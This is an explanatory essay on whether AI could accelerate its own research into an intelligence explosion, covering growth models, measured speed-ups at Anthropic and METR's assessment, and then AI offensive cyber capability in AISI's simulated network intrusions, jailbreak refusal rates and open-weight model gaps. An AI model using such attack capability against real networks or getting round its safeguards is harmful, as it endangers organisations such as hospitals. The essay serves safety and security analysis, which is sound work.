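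Counting researchers in this way ignores talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. That is hard to believe, and 20 million mediocre systems may be worth far fewer than 20 million good researchers. The same objection can also favour an explosion, because if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, making AI more intelligent would speed up research by more than the models assume.

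### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion reduce to one equation, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here *A* is some measure of how capable AI is, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹.

If *r* is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises, so AI keeps improving but by smaller and smaller percentages. If *r* is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, the rate rises, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. At *r* = 2, for example, that fraction is one half. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so the curve becomes vertical on a particular date.

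To find that date, we add up the time *A* needs for each small step on its way to infinity. If *A* starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is 1 per year, the total is

∫₁^∞ dA/Aʳ = 1/(r − 1) years

This gives 100 years at *r* = 1.01, 5 years at *r* = 1.2 and 2 years at *r* = 1.5. The table shows *A* along the way.

| Years from the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
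| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 | Vertical |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 98 | |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 | |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | Vertical | |

After one year, *A* is 2.7 at *r* = 1 and 3.1 at *r* = 1.2, a difference that a rough measure of AI capability could easily miss. After four years, the values differ by a factor of nearly 60. Ord warns that measurements of intelligence are noisy and that behaviour close to the threshold depends on very small differences, so data from a limited period can't show whether the curve will turn vertical.

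The exponent also depends on how we measure *A*. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady pace. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which has grown exponentially. The same history therefore gives *r* = 0 on the Elo scale and *r* = 1 on the more basic one.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely capable. Energy and materials are finite, and even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. Chan and colleagues also say that progress must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits. The equation could still describe progress well for a while, and if AI improved a thousandfold in that time, it would hardly matter that the equation failed later.

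Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. When a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its score has only risen to 100 per cent.

Ord makes two corrections to the usual picture. One is that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity on any date. In the equation dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but slowly relative to A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Something like this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

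His other correction concerns generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes before the next can use its result. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system arrives only after its makers have designed and trained it. If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The curve therefore can't turn vertical, however large the improvements are. If *A* starts at 2 and each round adds the square of its current value, it grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in four rounds, but it never reaches infinity. The continuous equation with the same numbers turns vertical halfway through the first round.

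The curve can go vertical only if generation times shrink quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, somebody has to build a new factory for each generation of chips, and even a software improvement takes time to test.

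Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, so an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over the research, then settle into a very fast exponential once the generations could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit. The exponential phase could still be explosive. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb is only exponential, but its generations are short enough for it to destroy a city. Even if AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, with no further acceleration, we would get a decade of progress every year.

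### Diminishing returns, and another *r*

Chan and colleagues also use the letter *r*, but for a different quantity, the "returns to research effort". This is roughly the number of times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of the research effort behind it. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about 20 times between the early 1970s and 2014. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that the research effort needed to sustain this grew about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The returns were therefore about 5, even though each new doubling took more research effort than the last.

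If AI does all the research, its effective workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software. When the returns are above 1, the workforce grows faster than steady progress requires, so progress accelerates. When they are below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of the research, and progress slows.

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper shows how this is related to Ord's exponent. It starts from

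dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵝEᵏ, with κ written here for the paper's λ

where *E* is the research effort, κ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* is proportional to *A*, then *A* has an exponent of 1 + κ − β, and this is Ord's *r*. Chan and colleagues define theirs as κ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when κ is greater than β, but otherwise they can be far apart. If κ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Chan and colleagues' *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.3. Anyone who put the 2 into the formula 1/(r − 1) would expect a vertical curve after one year instead of 3.3.

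The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's article for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of the returns for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

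On average, κ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes both versions of *r* about 1.39. They agree only because β is so close to 1. The value of κ is surprisingly high, since under the standard theory it should be at most 1. People who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many researchers should produce at most twice as much progress. A κ of 1.40 implies that they produce 2.6 times as much.

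Growth in computing power could be part of the explanation. It rose at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimated returns too high. They also list possible errors in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements made to a model after its main training.

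### Ten times as fast in a year and a half

From these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2⁰·³⁹, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, they take about 17 months in total.

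The 17 months begin only when AI has fully automated AI research, which has not happened. The calculation also assumes that the returns stay at the same level and that no other bottleneck appears. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the present pace and leaves out any immediate jump from having millions of new researchers.

The result is also quite sensitive to κ, whose value is doubtful. If κ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the returns would be 0.99 and progress would fade very slowly. If κ were 1 and the returns stayed at 1.39, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. With the original numbers, the formula reaches infinity after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold increase. Real progress cannot be infinite, so something the formula leaves out must slow it before then, and could well do so before the tenfold increase.

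### Computing power, data and time

β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but the calculation leaves out four other things that might slow AI research.

One is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra researchers may just wait to use them.

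*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explores this with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, here labour and computing power, in which ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold (2^(1/0.2) = 32 if the inputs have equal weight). At ρ = −1, the limit would be only twofold. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the formula can support almost any conclusion. Chan and colleagues' tenfold increase, for example, would be possible under the 30-fold limit but not under the twofold one.

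According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. But experiments may not have to grow, because researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones and might get better at it.

Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now get around this by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that work. AI research suits this method because a system can test a change to a program quickly, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

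Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration in narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from one in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A narrow acceleration could leave medicine and manufacturing largely unchanged. By contrast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in a sceptical Interconnects article called *State of play of AI progress*, expects AI to become more reliable at a wide range of tasks instead of superhuman at a few. He also thinks most of the constraints on software work will remain.

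Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of limit to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part. This is a good reason to doubt that a short burst of acceleration would continue. AI may instead keep taking over new tasks before the old bottlenecks slow progress, but we have little evidence about which tasks will stay hard to automate.

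The last obstacle is the time it takes to train a large model, which can be three months or more. At the tenfold pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, so it would double several times before a single training run finished. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, suggests that better algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving the same model after its main training. Both methods already exist, but nobody knows how far they can go. This delay is Ord's generation time again, and probably the most concrete reason to doubt the 17 months.

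### Several loops at once

Besides improving software, AI could design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects together and finds that feedback loops can reinforce one another.

Suppose that making software 1 per cent better speeds up software progress by 0.8 per cent and chip progress by 0.3 per cent, and that making chips 1 per cent better speeds up chip progress by 0.8 per cent and software progress by 0.3 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating only if a 1 per cent improvement speeds it up by more than 1 per cent, so neither technology could sustain acceleration alone. But when both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough.

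In their simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the curve turns vertical within six years. They say bottlenecks don't change this result if AI automates further tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, and Ord's point about generation time applies here too, because a chip factory takes years to build. The six-year result is more useful as a sign that the loops could be strong than as a forecast of when growth will surge.

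Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. On these estimates, the software loop, which could move fastest, is the least likely to work alone. An acceleration that depended on new factories would give governments and rivals more time to react.

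Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put a 60 per cent chance on a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and that computing power stays fixed. Software would therefore have to improve about six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

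A small group of people wrote much of this literature. Tom Davidson co-wrote the six-year simulation, both software papers for Forethought, and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent works would be.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and argues that its supporters have not given enough for the growth they assume. He expects ideas to get harder to find, bottlenecks to appear and physical limits to stop the process. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, computing power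 has grown exponentially for decades, but performance in chess and weather forecasting has improved only at a steady pace.

Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, and an estimate ranging from 0.38 to 2.71 doesn't come close to meeting it. His other objections are less decisive. Ideas about chips got much harder to find, yet the returns to research stayed far above 1. Physical limits rule out infinite growth but may be too distant to prevent a tenfold acceleration. The chess example depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's discussion of Elo ratings shows. But believers have the same problem, because they can't say how many extra researchers a more intelligent AI is worth.

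Bottlenecks are probably Thorstad's best objection, since nobody has good measurements of them. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how strong the whole loop is now, while people still do part of the research. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, but they think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

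## How far AI has begun to speed up AI research

Most of the equations for an intelligence explosion start from the day when AI does all AI research. That day has not come, but AI already does a large part of the work at the leading companies, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures on how much. The figures measure three different things that people often confuse:

- the share of the work that AI does
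- the speed-up of the work, or how much more researchers get done in a day than they would without AI
- the acceleration of progress, or how much faster AI systems are improving than before

An intelligence explosion requires an acceleration of progress. A company can have a very high share and a large speed-up with hardly any acceleration.

### A chain with one slow step

Suppose a team needs 50 days to test one idea for a better AI model. The researchers spend 10 days writing code and studying results, and an experiment runs for the other 40. Each idea builds on the result of the last, so the team has to test them one at a time.

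If AI does 80 per cent of the staff work almost instantly, the researchers spend 2 days on each idea instead of 10, a fivefold speed-up. But the experiment still takes 40 days, so each idea takes 42 days instead of 50, and the team gets through ideas only 19 per cent faster. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, AI as a whole improves about 10 per cent faster.

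If AI took over the last two days as well, the gain would rise only from 19 to 25 per cent. Shortening the experiment from 40 days to 10 would help far more, letting the team try more than four times as many ideas a year as it did at the start.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it. Claude was writing so much code that human code review became a new bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A later study by the company found that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) spend about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

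### The share of the work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counts only lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. By September Claude's share was over 90 per cent, according to a stock-market filing that Rai summarises in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

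Writing code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to AI working without people (AL5). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" at AL4, which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured.

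IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these ratings. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude then chose the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk in having Claude judge its own usefulness, and also that no standard method exists.

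The rise may also look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of all tasks to that level in six months.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. This is the company's own assessment. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

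### The speed-up of the work

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to the filing, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. But he assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

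Another method is to ask people. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Kwa's employer METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran its own survey and found a median speed-up of three times, but the value of people's work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). The two can differ because people use a fast tool for jobs they would otherwise not have bothered with. For example, AI might let someone make a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may not have been worth a day's work.

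Trials with software developers give good reason to distrust such answers. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI made developers' tasks take 19 per cent longer. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first one now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less. These later estimates are far below a fourfold speed-up, though they probably understate the true gain because the trial was missing some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

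Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up staff would leave it uncertain how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that at about 40-fold and offers a guess that about fivefold would be enough. If staff really were four times as productive in March, Anthropic was far from doubling the pace of progress by the first estimate and close to it by the second.

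### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.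 On Anthropic's own index of test results, the pace was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the increase in pace to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI.

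This was more than some close observers had expected. Thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that its own safety policy sets.

The finding is important but uncertain. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, so readers must take much of the finding on trust. The estimates also depend on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the tests, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

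According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because earlier tests understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up. A company can improve quickly by adopting ideas that others have already proved, but this doesn't speed up the field as a whole.

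By October, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. But if even 12-fold is an overestimate and AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic was much too cautious when it earlier thought a doubling would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

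### Task lengths and Epoch's index

METR's best-known measurement is how long a task an AI system can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The length has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. Chan and colleagues note that, if the recent trend continues, AI will handle research projects of several months by mid-2028.

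A model that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work, so a 12-hour task length doesn't mean a company can leave it alone for 12 hours. In spring 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's task length as "at least" 16 hours, about the longest its tests could measure. The blogger foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are expensive to build and check, so the latest results are especially noisy. The chart is therefore least reliable for the models that might be speeding up research.

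Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining the results of many tests into one score, so harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Using data to September 2026, it estimated that the rate since September 2024 was about 14 points a year, so progress was still fast but steady.

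The steady index seems to contradict METR, but METR studied one company and included models that nobody outside it had used. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The steady index is still a reason for caution, because it covers all the leading companies and anyone can examine it.

The 2024 acceleration also shows that faster progress does not prove a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People developed those models when the best AI could manage tasks of only a few minutes, so AI is unlikely to have done much of the research.

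### Doing the experiment and choosing it

AI has become very good at research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, whereas two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

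Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that improves on researchers' choices mainly when they are wrong could be a valuable assistant, but it isn't ready to direct the research.

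In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had them carry out the whole projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models might do better. However, when Epoch AI tested six models in November on tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

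### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

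They disagreed about the route. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often thought conceptual breakthroughs would be needed. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, which is a good reason to listen to them. But firm believers are also more likely to join those companies, whose investors reward big promises. Academics have an incentive to avoid bold predictions, and one told Field and colleagues that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

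Eleven of the 25 named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. They also split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One objected that the more exactly a regulator defines such a line, the less it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. Almost all liked the idea of more openness, which matters because half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves.

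These views don't represent the whole field, since the 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample. They are also more than a year old. Some interviewees saw 40-hour tasks as a milestone to watch for, when AI could manage tasks of an hour or two. About half a year later, Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours.

### How to tell whether the loop has started

AI is already helping to build better AI. In July, Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI could not yet keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips, but they thought its effect was getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree and think newer systems are probably approaching the point where they could.

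METR's result fits that view but can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's workforce more than quintupled between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. Steady growth in computing power alone can't explain why the pace increased, but nobody knows how much of the faster pace would remain if that growth stopped.

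A runaway process also requires a pace that keeps rising. If better AI assistants cut the doubling time of software quality from 4.5 months to 2.25 and it stayed there, progress would be very fast but not runaway. In a self-sustaining loop with the returns that Chan and colleagues assume, four successive doublings would take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers an upward bend in test results the clearest sign of acceleration. Such a bend would be a useful warning, but the one in 2024 had a human cause. In a better test, a company would give one team a fixed number of people and chips and let it upgrade only its AI assistants. The company would then record how much computing power the team needed to train a model of a given ability, and how long each halving of that amount took. If the halvings kept taking less time, and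 the models also improved at work that is hard to score, that would be strong evidence that the loop was sustaining itself. None of the published figures comes from such a test. At the speeds above, four halvings would take about a year, so a company that began at the start of 2027 could have a first result early in 2028.

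## AI in computer security, and whether defenders keep pace

Nobody has yet shown that AI research can sustain its own acceleration, but we can already see in computer security how well people cope when AI improves quickly. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal break in or help the program's makers repair it. Whether defenders keep pace depends largely on who gets the system first and how long a repair takes to reach everyone who needs it.

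### Tasks that double in length

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests new models before their release, measures task length much as METR does. But it uses small, self-contained security tasks and a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's task length on this measure was 16 minutes.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

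The February estimate looks fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate tests of software tasks give 4.2 months. The spring results are harder to interpret because the tests were almost too easy for the models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

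### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI also builds simulated company networks and tells models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May.

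The improvement from three successes to six may be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random across the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The spread of this ability to other models is stronger evidence of progress. CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI, reports that four publicly released models had completed the simulation by July.

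The Last Ones is a test network with no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers planted a route through the network, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Completing a 20-hour attack under these conditions shows skill, but defenders of a real network might notice the attack and stop it before it finished.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted route through it. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2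 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This removes some objections to the earlier test but leaves the most important one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up let them start further inside the network than intended. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

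How much the lack of defenders in these tests matters depends on the organisation under attack. The median run took 15 hours, which gives a bank with staff watching its network all night that long to notice it. At a firm that checks alerts only in office hours, a run of that length could start at six on a Friday evening and finish before half past nine on Saturday morning, before anyone checked. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need active human defenders, even though such tests are much more expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

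### A head start for defenders

AI companies have responded partly by controlling who can use their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws the model could find. The same month, OpenAI expanded a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

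Two British government pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That is useful work, but it is hard to judge how much safer it made those systems without knowing how many flaws remain, or how many of the fixed ones an attacker would have found.

When a company releases a model more widely, it has to rely on the model refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test that used tricks to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers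 risky, so a persistent attacker may lose access before succeeding.

None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its makers can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. So the head start lasts only until open models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

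If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a 4-to-7-month gap means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a small budget could therefore afford many failed runs.

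The security writer Tom Uren was premature in June when he argued, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), that the restrictions had already become pointless. In July CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, which its Chinese maker was about to release with open weights. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Another test measured how fully a model can exploit known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level in its 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in about 20. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

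### Four to seven months in a hospital

For a hospital, the gap has to be long enough for someone to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. Suppose a company with early access to a new model finds a flaw in hospital software a month after the model's release. The supplier takes three months to write and issue a fix, about the 90 days that researchers usually allow before they publish a flaw. The hospital then needs two months to test the fix and install it on every machine.

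That makes six months. If open models are seven months behind, the hospital finishes with a month to spare. If they are four months behind, the hospital is unprotected for two months in which attackers might use an open model to find the same flaw.

Two months is a fair guess for how long a hospital takes to install a repair. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft had issued a repair for the flaw it used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". A hospital that managed this would still have a total delay of about four months, because most of the delay comes before the repair reaches it. If the gap is four months, that would leave the hospital no margin.

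A small firm may be better or worse off, depending on where its email and accounts run. A big provider can repair its servers for every customer in one night, but an old computer in a cupboard may never be repaired. The NCSC says organisations should take old systems offline when they can't check, repair or monitor them. That is sensible advice for the old computer, but a hospital would find it much harder to follow for a scanner it uses every day.

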